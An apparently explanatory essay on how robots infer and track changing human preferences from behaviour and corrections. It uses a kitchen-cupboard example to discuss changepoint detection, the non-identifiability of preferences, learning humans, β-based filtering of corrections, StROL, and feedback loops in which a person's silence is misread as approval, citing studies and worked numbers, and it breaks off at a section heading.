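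A person with a sore shoulder can still lift light cups to the high shelf. If they still prefer that shelf, they put each light cup on the low shelf with probability 0.2, compared with 0.8 if their preference has changed. Each light cup on the low shelf therefore multiplies the odds of a new preference by 4. Two such cups change the odds from 5 to 1 for a sore shoulder to 16 to 5, or about 3 to 1, for a new preference.

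| What the robot has seen | No change | New preference | Sore shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Five heavy plates on the low shelf | 0.3% | 17% | 83% |
| The same plates, then two light cups on the low shelf | 0.1% | 76% | 24% |
| The same plates, then two light cups on the high shelf | 0.4% | 1% | 98% |

A robot with no "shoulder" hypothesis has only two possible explanations. It starts with odds of 20 to 1 against a change, and each low plate multiplies the odds of a change by 4. After five low plates, the odds are 4^5 / 20, or about 51 to 1 in favour. After 20 plates, 16 of them low, they are about 840,000 to 1 in favour. The extra plates make the robot more certain but no more likely to be right.

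More cautious settings delay this problem but don't solve it. With the cumulative sum test, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms from slips about 17 times rarer. But if the person has a sore shoulder and is putting away only heavy plates, the higher threshold only postpones the mistake from about the fifth plate to the eighth. A smaller step size also only delays the mistake.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, also use repetition to filter out accidents, in a test for personal assistants. They built the test from more than a million social-media events, nearly 64 per cent of them skipped posts. A skip may mean dislike, but the user may also have been busy or distracted. They therefore infer nothing from a single skip, and accept a long-term preference only if at least 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or about 100 implicit ones support it. This works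 well when the accidents are unrelated. But a sore shoulder affects how a person handles every heavy plate, so the changed behaviour would pass the threshold of 20 after a few loads of the dishwasher and be accepted as a preference.

The cups help the robot tell a sore shoulder from a changed preference only because it makes assumptions about how a sore shoulder affects where the person puts dishes. If reaching up hurts even without a heavy load, the person might put half the cups on the low shelf. Two low cups would then leave a sore shoulder about twice as likely as a changed preference. The robot also has to record how heavy each dish is, or it will treat the two cups like any other dishes on the low shelf.

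### Behaviour alone does not reveal the preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a much more general version of this problem. It divides a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and limitations, such as a sore shoulder. The robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

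Their first result is that any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour the robot saw. At the cupboard, someone who puts four dishes in five on the low shelf could be

- a person who wants dishes low and usually succeeds
- a person who wants dishes high and usually does the opposite of what they want
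- a person who wants nothing in particular and puts dishes low out of habit
- a person who wants only to make these exact movements, wherever the dishes end up.

All four people will place the next thousand dishes the same way, but they need different help. The first would like the robot to use the low shelf, and the second would like it to use the high one. The third doesn't mind, and the fourth would rather the robot left the dishes alone.

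Hedging can reduce the robot's worst-case loss, but Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, a robot that puts half the dishes on each shelf gets half of them wrong, whichever shelf the person wants.

The robot can't rule out the absurd explanations among these by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Each explanation is a planner and a reward that together generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to that description, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so they are among the shortest available.

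A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each bias is. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's preferences would have to include such details. *Preferences and biases the information argument* states that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest has to come from another source.

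This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The sensible explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the explanation isn't necessarily longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. A person's wants and weaknesses might be the most compact way to describe what they do. The same argument could also be made against using simplicity in physics. One could say that the universe's initial state contained its whole history and that the laws of nature only replay it, but physicists still rely on simplicity with good results.

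However, this objection doesn't affect one of their results. A person who wants dishes high and tries to get what they want behaves the same as a person who wants dishes low and tries to avoid what they want. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple, and a robot can't use simplicity to tell a preference from its exact opposite.

### What a robot has to assume

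Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must make such assumptions too, because the theorem applies to any observer. They often agree on when someone has made a mistake, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

*Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple assumption can single out even a very complicated reward. Noisily rational choice is already such an assumption, and it rules out a person who does the opposite of what they want. Another is that a sore shoulder affects the handling of heavy things more than light ones. A designer has to supply both assumptions, because the robot can't learn them by watching the person handle dishes.

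Shah and colleagues accepted the impossibility result and tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They let a neural network learn how simulated people plan, instead of specifying the people's biases in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone could do the opposite of what they want in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational, or that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can study their planning there.

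The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, robots will need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the ones researchers know about.

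Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices over time. Suppose a person chooses between two shelves in two situations, such as holding a heavy plate and holding a light cup. Their behaviour provides two numbers, which are how often they use the low shelf in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count 11 unknowns in such a case across the person's preferences, beliefs about consequences and concern for the future. Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which would be a poor assumption for someone who wrongly thinks a shelf is loose. Sometimes they can instead assume the preference and infer the beliefs. For example, a tennis player presumably wants to win, so researchers could use players' serves to infer what they believed about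 their chances.

Another solution is to watch the person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The light cups use the same idea. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann, who do not assume this, say that watching someone in many environments need not help. The robot can use the cups to tell a sore shoulder from a new preference because it knows how a sore shoulder affects what a person does. Without such knowledge, it could not tell a person who wants the dishes low from one who wants them high and always does the opposite, whichever dishes it watched them put away.

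Even knowing how a person is irrational is not always enough to infer their preferences. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount the future this way generally doesn't contain enough information to work out what would be best for them.

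In other cases, a person's limitation can make their behaviour more informative if the robot knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A robot that knew they were short-sighted gained about half the information it needed to identify the right reward. Similarly, if the robot knows that the person's shoulder hurts and they still put a heavy serving dish on the high shelf, that is strong evidence that they care where it goes.

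The benefit depends on having the right model, though the model doesn't have to be exact. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial belief. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than treating the bias as noise. If this carries over to the kitchen, a robot would benefit from including a "sore shoulder" hypothesis even if it didn't know how sore the shoulder was. All these results come from simulations, because researchers can't check the robot's answer against a real person's true reward.

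### When the person is still learning

Someone who has just moved in may put half the dishes on the high shelf in the first week and four in five there by the third. Their behaviour has changed, but they may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as keeping the dishes safe and the counter clear. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives three everyday cases: people get better at a task while showing a robot how to do it, they find out what music they like by listening to it, and they come to understand the instructions for labelling images by labelling some.

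Giles and Chan studied what happens when an observer wrongly assumes that such a person follows a fixed policy, meaning that the person's probability of choosing each action in a given situation never changes. In their main test, a simulated person moved around a grid of 25 squares, sometimes slipping sideways. The grid contained a hole and two rewards of unknown size. The observer started by giving each of the 25 possible combinations of rewards a probability of 4 per cent.

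An observer that assumed a fixed policy gave the true combination a probability barely above 4 per cent after watching a learner make 181 attempts. Assuming that the person was learning when they in fact followed a fixed policy was about as harmful, and left the observer's estimate hardly better than it was at the start. Treating everyone as a learner is therefore not a safe default for a kitchen robot.

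The early attempts misled the observer most. As the learner's behaviour settled, it came closer to what the observer expected, and each new attempt became more useful. Giles and Chan see this as a reason for the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record their demonstrations. In a home, a robot could give less weight to someone's first weeks in a new kitchen. This wouldn't work for a change of preference, because the most recent dishes matter most and the person may have used the kitchen for years.

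The observer didn't need to know exactly how the person learned. Giles and Chan varied a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much later rewards affect the person's view of earlier moves. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the right combination a probability of at least 20 per cent whenever it assumed a value between 0 and 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as assuming the person didn't learn at all.

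An observer with the right model can sometimes learn more from a beginner than from an expert. Giles and Chan explain why with a choice between two actions. If one usually produces an apple and the other a banana, an expert who prefers apples will mostly choose the first, which reveals the preference. But if each action produces either fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to favour one, and their choices reveal nothing. A beginner doesn't know the odds, so they may switch actions because they didn't like the result. An observer who sees them choose the first action, get a banana and then try the second can infer that they probably wanted an apple.

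Suppose a newcomer puts a tall glass on the cupboard's high shelf, it tips over, and they put the next glass on a low one. A robot that saw the glass tip over can infer that the newcomer cares about breakages, but a robot that assumes a fixed policy and records only the placements learns nothing from one glass placed high and one placed low.

Learners are more informative than experts only in some conditions. In the grid, learners revealed more than people with a fixed policy when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when people chose consistently (β = 10). In a set of randomly generated environments, learners revealed less per attempt but more in total. Giles and Chan's explanation is that an expert repeatedly faces the same choice, while a learner reacts to many different experiences. They tested only simulated learners, and say that researchers still need to check whether people learn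 the way their model assumes.

More recent theory shows how much the answer depends on the kind of learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* first considers someone whose average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero over time. An observer can learn which action this person likes best, but in general nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Someone who has always used the high shelf may strongly prefer it, or may like both shelves equally and have no reason to change. To find the best action, the observer can assume that the person's latest choice is the right one. This would work badly for the person at the cupboard, who keeps making slips however long they have lived there.

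The second kind of learner gradually settles into noisily rational choice. For this learner, the observer can estimate the whole reward, including how much the person cares, by counting how often the person has chosen each action since the beginning. The early choices are misleading, but they affect the estimate less as more choices are recorded.

Following this advice is the best way to learn from someone who is still learning, but it is one of the worst ways to track a real change of preference, because the robot would adapt as slowly as one with a shrinking step size. The robot therefore has to judge whether the person is still learning or has changed their mind, and a few weeks of dish placements may fit both explanations.

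### Lasting shifts and temporary deviations

If the robot can't identify the cause, it can still wait to see whether the change lasts. Lim, Li and Stein (2026) tested this in a smart home with *AdaHome*, an assistant that controls lights, heaters and other devices through a small language model running on a home computer. A command such as "movie night" can mean different settings for different people, so the assistant remembers which settings the user confirmed or corrected.

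When a new command arrives, AdaHome looks up to ten similar past commands and takes a weighted average of whether each device was on. The weight of a past command is

(similarity to the new command)³ × exp(−0.1 × days since it was given).

A memory loses half its influence in about seven days. One unusual evening can't outweigh a long routine, but a new routine gradually outweighs the old one.

Lim and colleagues compared this with a more common design, which retrieves similar past preferences and adds them to the language model's instructions. They built 30 sequences of eight commands each. In some, the user wanted the same settings throughout. In others, the user deviated briefly and then returned to the old settings, and in others still, the user switched permanently to new ones.

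| Measure | AdaHome | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to a stable preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returned to the old preference after a temporary deviation | 80% | 10% |
| Adapted to a lasting shift | 100% | 30% |
| Average delay in adapting | 2.6 turns | 2.0 turns |

AdaHome took slightly longer to adapt than the retrieval system (0.6 turns) but was much more reliable. The retrieval system tended to overwrite the old preference after a single deviation, yet failed to adapt to most lasting shifts. Combining evidence from several evenings therefore improved both recovery and adaptation.

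The percentages come from few cases. If Lim and colleagues divided the sequences evenly, there were ten of each kind, and a recovery rate of 80 per cent means eight out of ten. They constructed the sequences from a small set of scenarios without running a user study, so the results don't show how often real people deviate or for how long. The users in these sequences also stated what they wanted to do, such as watch a film, whereas a robot at the cupboard sees only a bowl on a shelf.

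AdaHome responds to how long a change lasts, not to what caused it. Suppose someone asks for "movie night" once a day. After four evenings with the light on, three with the light off are enough for "off" to have the greater weight. This happens whether the person's taste has changed or they have had a headache for three days. The one temporary deviation that Lim and colleagues print in full lasts a single turn, which is the easiest case for this method. A sore shoulder can last for weeks, and by then AdaHome's formula would treat the behaviour it causes as a new preference.

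In that example, the user also gives the reason in the command, "cozy evening mode (I have a headache)", and wants the light off as well as the heater on. Knowing about the headache should help the assistant recognise the change as temporary. But AdaHome reduces a command to one or two words that capture its main intent before storing it, so it would probably leave out the headache.

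## Learning less from actions the model explains badly

AdaHome needs several evenings to work out whether a change will last. A robot can also judge each action as it happens, and learn less from one that none of its hypotheses explains well. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this method for robot arms that people correct by pushing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task.

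### Estimating how well any preference fits

Designers usually fix β, the number that represents how consistently a person acts on their preference, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the preference. If one preference fits the person's actions well, the robot estimates a high β for that preference. If the actions look random under every preference, only a β near zero fits, and the robot infers that the person cares about something it has no feature for.

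Suppose the cupboard robot considers two values of β. At ln 4, the person uses their preferred shelf 80 per cent of the time, and at 0, they place dishes at random. If eight of ten dishes go on the high shelf, a preference for that shelf makes the placements 6.9 times as likely as random placement does. If five go on each shelf, random placement makes them 9.3 times as likely as either preference does. The person may be following a rule the robot doesn't model, perhaps sorting the dishes by colour. A robot with β fixed at ln 4 can't conclude that neither preference explains the placements, so its estimate of the preferred shelf will keep changing.

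Because β and the weights affect behaviour only through their product, Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights so that β alone represents consistency. How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the task. They suggest a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore the action and carry on.

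One dish placed in the cupboard can never produce a low β, because some preference always explains the placement better than chance. For example, a dish on the low shelf has a probability of 0.8 if the person prefers that shelf and 0.5 if they place dishes at random. A push on a robot arm contains more information because it has a direction and a force as well as a result.

### Turning a push into a smaller update

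A full belief over β and the weights is again too slow to compute during a push, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot works out what the push did to the features it knows about, then finds the easiest push that would have had the same effect. Its estimate is

β = k / (2λ × (squared effort of the actual push − squared effort of the easiest push)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ sets how much effort matters.

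For example, suppose there are two dimensions, λ is 1, and the robot knows only about height. A person who pushes down with force 1 and sideways with force 0.3 has a squared effort of 1.09. The easiest push with the same effect on height has a squared effort of 1, so β is about 11. If the person instead pushes down with force 1 and sideways with force 3, the squared effort is 10 and β is only 0.11. The arm goes down equally far both times, but in the second case the person probably wasn't trying to lower it.

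Similarly, someone who only wants a bowl lower would move it to the space directly below. If that space is free but they carry the bowl to the far end of the low shelf, next to the sink, height was probably not their main concern.

To turn β into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. This showed them which values of β are typical when the robot knows the relevant feature and which are typical when it doesn't. The robot compares each new push with both groups. The update is then

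new θ = old θ + step size × P(well explained) × (features after the correction − features before).

With a probability of 1, this is the plain gradient update for corrections. With a probability of 0, the robot learns nothing.

Suppose the robot's weight on height is 1, its step size is 0.5, and the person moves a bowl from the high shelf to the low one, which changes the height feature by −1. If the probability that the correction is well explained is 0.9, the weight falls by 0.45 to 0.55. If the probability is 0.1, the weight falls by only 0.05 to 0.95. If the person keeps repeating the correction, the weight becomes negative at the third correction in the first case and at the twenty-first in the second. The plain update also needs three corrections, so the filter barely slows learning when the model explains the corrections well, but makes it seven times slower when the model explains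 them badly.

### Tests with people and a robot arm

In the study of demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model included three features: movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It allowed 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

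When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the robot still identified the right weights, but the most probable β fell from about 100 to about 1. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot assigned low values of β to every combination of weights, as intended.

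The robot can also lose confidence even when it has the right feature. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula dropped straight to the table and stayed there. A single natural demonstration therefore looked noisy and gave no clear answer, although all 12 demonstrations combined gave one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people act.

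Another 12 people each corrected the arm with single pushes, to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The robot did not learn during this test. Afterwards, the researchers varied which features it knew about and calculated β for each push. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). When it didn't, β was close to zero. The pushes still changed the features it did know, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that nobody had expressed.

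Another 12 people took part in the online study, where the robot updated its weights during the task. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the feature that people needed to correct. Each person worked with both a robot that used a fixed β and one that estimated β.

| | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
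|---|---|---|
| Difference between the actual and the desired path | No significant difference between the methods (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot used the estimated β. They did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the filter prevents the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature. If someone wants the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the robot will keep tilting it.

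Bobu and colleagues showed participants the path to teach before each task, so what participants wanted from the robot stayed fixed. They leave the study of people who change their minds to future work.

### When the wrong hypothesis fits well

One part of the demonstration study shows how the defence can fail. The researchers again asked the 12 people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the person now started in a different position. The robot still had no feature for distance from the person. In one group of demonstrations, the path that kept the cup away from the body also kept it well away from the laptop. From a typical demonstration in this group, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about keeping the cup away from the laptop.

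The other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. A demonstration from this group gave a low β for every combination of weights, as it should have. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence was lower than in the earlier test where people wanted to avoid the laptop, but avoiding the laptop still had a somewhat higher β than the alternatives.

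This failure occurs because a high β means only that some preference in the robot's list explains the action well, and that preference may be wrong. In this study, the two distances changed together along the first group's paths. At the cupboard, suppose the person starts wanting dishes near the sink, and the low shelf is closer to it. The robot has a feature for height but none for distance to the sink. Four dishes in five go on the low shelf, as they would if the person preferred that shelf for its height, so β is high and the filter lets every update through.

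For the same reason, the filter does little about many other causes of changed behaviour, such as a sore shoulder. It works against actions that resemble none of the known preferences, but when the robot keeps mistaking another cause for a preference, the person's actions usually fit one of the known preferences closely.

Giving a robot more features does not necessarily help. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more preferences a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit any given action by chance. The robot then needs more actions, from more varied situations, to find out that no single preference fits them all. This made the second group's demonstrations useful, as they came from people who had the same goal but took a different route.

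### Changing the learning rule itself

A filter that discounts badly explained actions reduces bad updates but cannot improve them. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) point out in *StROL* that it may also leave a robot learning nothing from a person whose actions are very noisy, because the model explains few of them well. Their method changes the learning rule so that imperfect actions still move the robot's estimate in the right direction.

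They treat the learner as a dynamical system, as Bajcsy and colleagues did to calculate learning times, with the person's true preference as the point where the robot's estimate should come to rest. The error is the true weights minus the estimate. An action brings the estimate closer to the truth if

(length of the move)² < 2 × (error · move),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two feature by feature and adding the results.

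With one feature, this means the estimate must move in the right direction and by less than twice the error. Suppose the robot's estimate of the weight on height is 1 and the person's true weight is now −1. The estimate is off by 2, so any downward move of less than 4 helps. Once the estimate reaches −0.9, only a downward move of less than 0.2 helps. A step of 0.5 would take it to −1.4, further from the true weight than before. In this way, someone who pushes too hard can make a robot arm swing back and forth around the behaviour they want.

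Mehta and colleagues keep the designer's learning rule and add a correction term produced by a small neural network. They train the network before the robot meets anyone. Training requires a prior, which describes the preferences people are likely to have, and a model of how people make mistakes. The training program draws a true preference from the prior, calculates the action that would best teach that preference, and adds random noise to the action. It then adjusts the network so that as many of these noisy actions as possible satisfy the condition above.

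The resulting rule pulls the estimate towards preferences that are likely under the prior. Suppose that, under the prior, people put a weight of either 1 or −1 on height. If a person's clumsy correction would move the estimate only to −0.3 under the original update, StROL can move it further towards −1. StROL limits the correction term to the size of the original update, so with one feature the term can cancel or double the update but never reverse it.

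### How well StROL worked

The researchers tested StROL on 100 simulated people, each of whom corrected a robot arm for five time steps. Each person wanted the arm either to go to a plate and avoid a cup or to do the reverse. The researchers' code repository, VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, lists the average regret, which is how much worse the robot's path was than the ideal path, judged by the person's preference.

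| Simulated people | Plain gradient update | Filter based on β | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, with 25% noise | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise and a consistent 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences that do not follow the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The percentages are relative to the strongest possible push. StROL kept its advantage when people were much noisier than in training, but not when their preferences didn't follow the prior. The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. A version that learned its whole rule without starting from the designer's had a regret of 3.69 under training conditions.

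In a second simulation, a self-driving car inferred whether the driver behind it meant to change lanes. StROL's error was 0.31 under training conditions, compared with 0.59 for the plain update and 0.58 for the filter. With much noisier drivers, it did about as well as the older methods. The same was true with an incorrect prior, as in the first simulation.

Twelve people then taught a real arm three tasks. In two of them, it had to carry a cup to a plate while avoiding a pitcher. In the other, it had to move the cup away from the plate, the pitcher and the table. Regret averaged 1.03 with StROL, 2.42 with the filter and 4.90 with a method that updates one feature at a time. People spent an average of 1.4 seconds correcting the arm with StROL, 2.2 with the filter and 2.5 with the one-feature method. They also found StROL more intuitive to teach. With the other methods, some people gave up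 after a few corrections. One task lay outside StROL's prior, but the averages combine all three, so they don't show how much of StROL's advantage remained on that task.

Before each task, the participants saw the behaviour they were to teach, and the robot retained nothing between trials. Only a simulation tested a change of preference, with a simulated person giving corrections for one task during the first two time steps and for another during the remaining three. VT-Collab report that people could still convey what they wanted more efficiently with StROL than with the other methods.

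This result is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Both tasks came from the prior, so the robot had trained to learn the new preference as well as the old one. It had also received only two corrections before the change, so it had little earlier evidence to outweigh. For a household robot, a change to something its designer didn't expect matters more, and in that case the prior can make the robot harder to teach. Mehta and colleagues warn that without a limit on the correction term, the robot may always return to the preferences it expects, leaving the person unable to teach it anything else. They recommend a weaker correction when the designer has no reliable prior.

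### A new preference can look like noise

Both methods protect the robot by making it rely more on its existing model than on a surprising action. But after a silent change in preference, the existing model is wrong. For a robot whose model includes only shelves, a person who starts putting bowls on the windowsill provides the same kind of evidence as a person who puts one down there to answer the phone. A filter that stops the robot from treating the second case as a change in preference also stops it from learning the real change in the first.

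The conflict is mild if the robot already has a feature for the new preference. A person who now prefers the low shelf will move bowls straight down, and the efficiency of that movement doesn't depend on what the robot believed before. The full formula by Bobu and colleagues is still slightly biased towards the old preference, because it also includes how well the correction's result fits the robot's current weights. Suppose the movement alone leaves even odds that the correction is well explained, and the formula's setting for the spread of meaningless corrections is 1. Moving a bowl to the low shelf then leads to 93 per cent of the full step if the robot already believes the person prefers that shelf, but 64 per cent if it believes the opposite.

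A bigger problem arises if the robot estimates β from a long record and assumes a fixed preference. Suppose the person puts 16 of 20 dishes on the high shelf, switches, and puts 16 of the next 20 on the low shelf. Each shelf now has 20 dishes, so the best-fitting β is 0. The robot would conclude that its model doesn't explain the person's choices, even though the person was equally consistent before and after the switch. It can correct this mistake by allowing for a change in preference while it estimates β. Even for someone who switches only once in 200 dishes, a single switch after the twentieth dish is about nine times as probable as random placement.

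Statisticians face the same conflict when they work with streams of measurements. *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams* (2020) describes it as a tradeoff between ignoring outliers and adapting to real changes.

 

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, found that many traditional detectors infer extra changes to fit outliers. They cap how much any one observation can count. Suppose a robot chooses the explanation with the fewest penalty points, where an unexplained push adds at most 4, however hard it is, and each assumed change of preference adds 10. Explaining one violent shove as a change and a change back would add 20 points, so the robot treats it as an outlier, which adds only 4. Leaving three pushes in a row unexplained would add 12, so the robot instead infers a single lasting change that explains all three and adds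 10. But with the cap, one emphatic correction counts no more than a moderate one, even if the person meant it.

### Which observations separate the two

Repetition is the most useful sign of a new preference. Suppose a person can put a dish in any of five places. A meaningless placement is equally likely to be in any of them. A person with a new preference puts the dish in one favourite place, unknown to the robot, with probability 0.8, and in each of the others with probability 0.05.

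| Unexpected placements | How well a new preference explains them, compared with meaningless placement |
|---|---|
| One | Equally well |
| Two in the same place | 3.3 times as well |
| Three in the same place | 13 times as well |
| Four in the same place | 51 times as well |
| Four in four different places | About a twentieth as well |

The first dish in an unexpected place is no evidence of whether the person has a new preference or the placement is meaningless, so a filter can classify it correctly only by luck. If the robot initially considers meaningless placement 20 times as likely as a new preference, the fourth dish on the windowsill makes a new preference the more likely explanation. The robot must remember where the dishes went, but it doesn't need to have listed the windowsill as a possible preference.

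A filter that shrinks each update and then discards the action loses this evidence. *Sequential online prediction in the presence of outliers and change points* (2019) offers a better method for streams of measurements, which stores consecutive outliers without learning from them. If the method then infers a change, the stored outliers become its new training data. A cupboard robot that did this would learn nothing from the first three bowls on the windowsill until the fourth appeared, and would then learn from all four at full strength.

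A robot can use repetition to tell a new preference from an accident, but not from a correlated feature, just as more heavy plates could not rule out a sore shoulder. Observing the person in different circumstances can help here too. If the person still puts dishes low when the sink is full and they are drying the dishes across the room, distance from the sink becomes a less likely explanation.

### Newer work on imperfect corrections

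Several recent methods make weaker assumptions about what a correction means. Wang assumes only that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced, not that it is the best possible. Someone who moves a bowl from the high shelf to the table may have chosen the table only because it was the nearest free surface. Comparing the two movements moment by moment identified the person's goal much more accurately than comparing the whole movements. Wang has not yet used what the model learns to change a robot's behaviour.

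Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that demonstrations leave unclear. A feature that a person controls carefully varies little between demonstrations, so wide variation may mean the person hasn't shown that feature properly. Their robot says which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random requests or passive observation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's belief and choose what to ask. If a person's preferred height changed silently, height would vary widely between old and new placements. A robot using this signal might notice that height was unclear, but it would need the order of the placements to see that the preference had switched.

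The timing of a correction is also informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Adding the timing to the initial grip and direction of the push improved the estimate of the person's goal for all but the latest corrections. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. The study also found that several features of the robot's motion together predicted interventions better than a noisily rational model based on efficiency alone. A low β in the filter may therefore mean that the model of how people correct robots is wrong, even if the list of preferences is complete.

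How often corrections are mistaken also depends on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would succeed in either 25 or 75 per cent of its attempts without correction. People were more likely to give the stronger robot corrections it didn't need and to withhold necessary corrections from the weaker one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A filter calibrated on a clumsy robot could therefore give corrections too much weight once the robot has improved.

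## When the robot's own behaviour changes the person

In the study by Wang and colleagues, people withheld necessary corrections more often from the weaker robot. A robot with an outdated model of someone also performs badly, so that person may withhold the corrections it needs to update the model. This is a feedback loop in which the robot acts on its estimate, the person adjusts to the robot, and the robot treats the adjustment as evidence of what the person wants.

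### When silence counts as approval

Suppose the person has come to prefer the low shelf without saying so, but the robot keeps putting dishes on the high one. At first the person moves most of them down, but after a week they tire of this and leave the dishes where the robot puts them. Wang and colleagues note that a robot can treat a lack of intervention as endorsement. Such a robot would conclude that the person objected at first and then came to prefer the high shelf.

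The loop can make a detector that would otherwise work well miss a change in preference. Suppose the robot uses the cumulative sum test, adding one for each misplaced dish the person moves and subtracting one for each they leave. If the probability that the person moves a misplaced dish stays at 0.8, the robot will eventually detect the change. But if the probability starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.9 after each dish, the person is more likely to leave a misplaced dish than to move it from the sixth dish on, so the sum tends to fall.

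| Threshold | Average delay if the person keeps correcting | Chance of ever detecting the change if the person tires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 dishes | 94% |
| 3 | 4.5 dishes | 70% |
| 4 | 6.1 dishes | 45% |

A threshold of 4 was among the best choices for someone who keeps correcting the robot, but with someone who tires of correcting it, the robot misses more than half of all changes. In that case, guarding against false alarms can prevent the robot from ever adapting.

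One remedy is to treat silence as weaker evidence. Wang tests an adapted version of MILE, an earlier method that assumes people tend to step in when they expect the robot's behaviour to fall short of what they want by more than some threshold. Under this assumption, silence may mean only that stepping in wasn't worth the effort. At the cupboard, a dish left on the high shelf multiplies the odds of "high" by 0.8 / (1 − c), where c is the probability that the person would move the dish if they wanted it on the low shelf. The odds rise by a factor of 4 when c is 0.8 but only 1.3 when c is 0.4, and at 0.2 silence is no evidence. But the robot can't easily tell when c has fallen, because a tired person and a satisfied one both leave the dishes alone.

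Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues had good reason to keep correcting the robot, because the researchers had told them that it was learning from their feedback and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed a script for all 64 placements and learned nothing. The study doesn't show whether people gave up because their corrections had no effect, but a home robot that adapts too slowly would similarly leave its user making corrections with little visible effect.

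### Changed behaviour and changed preferences

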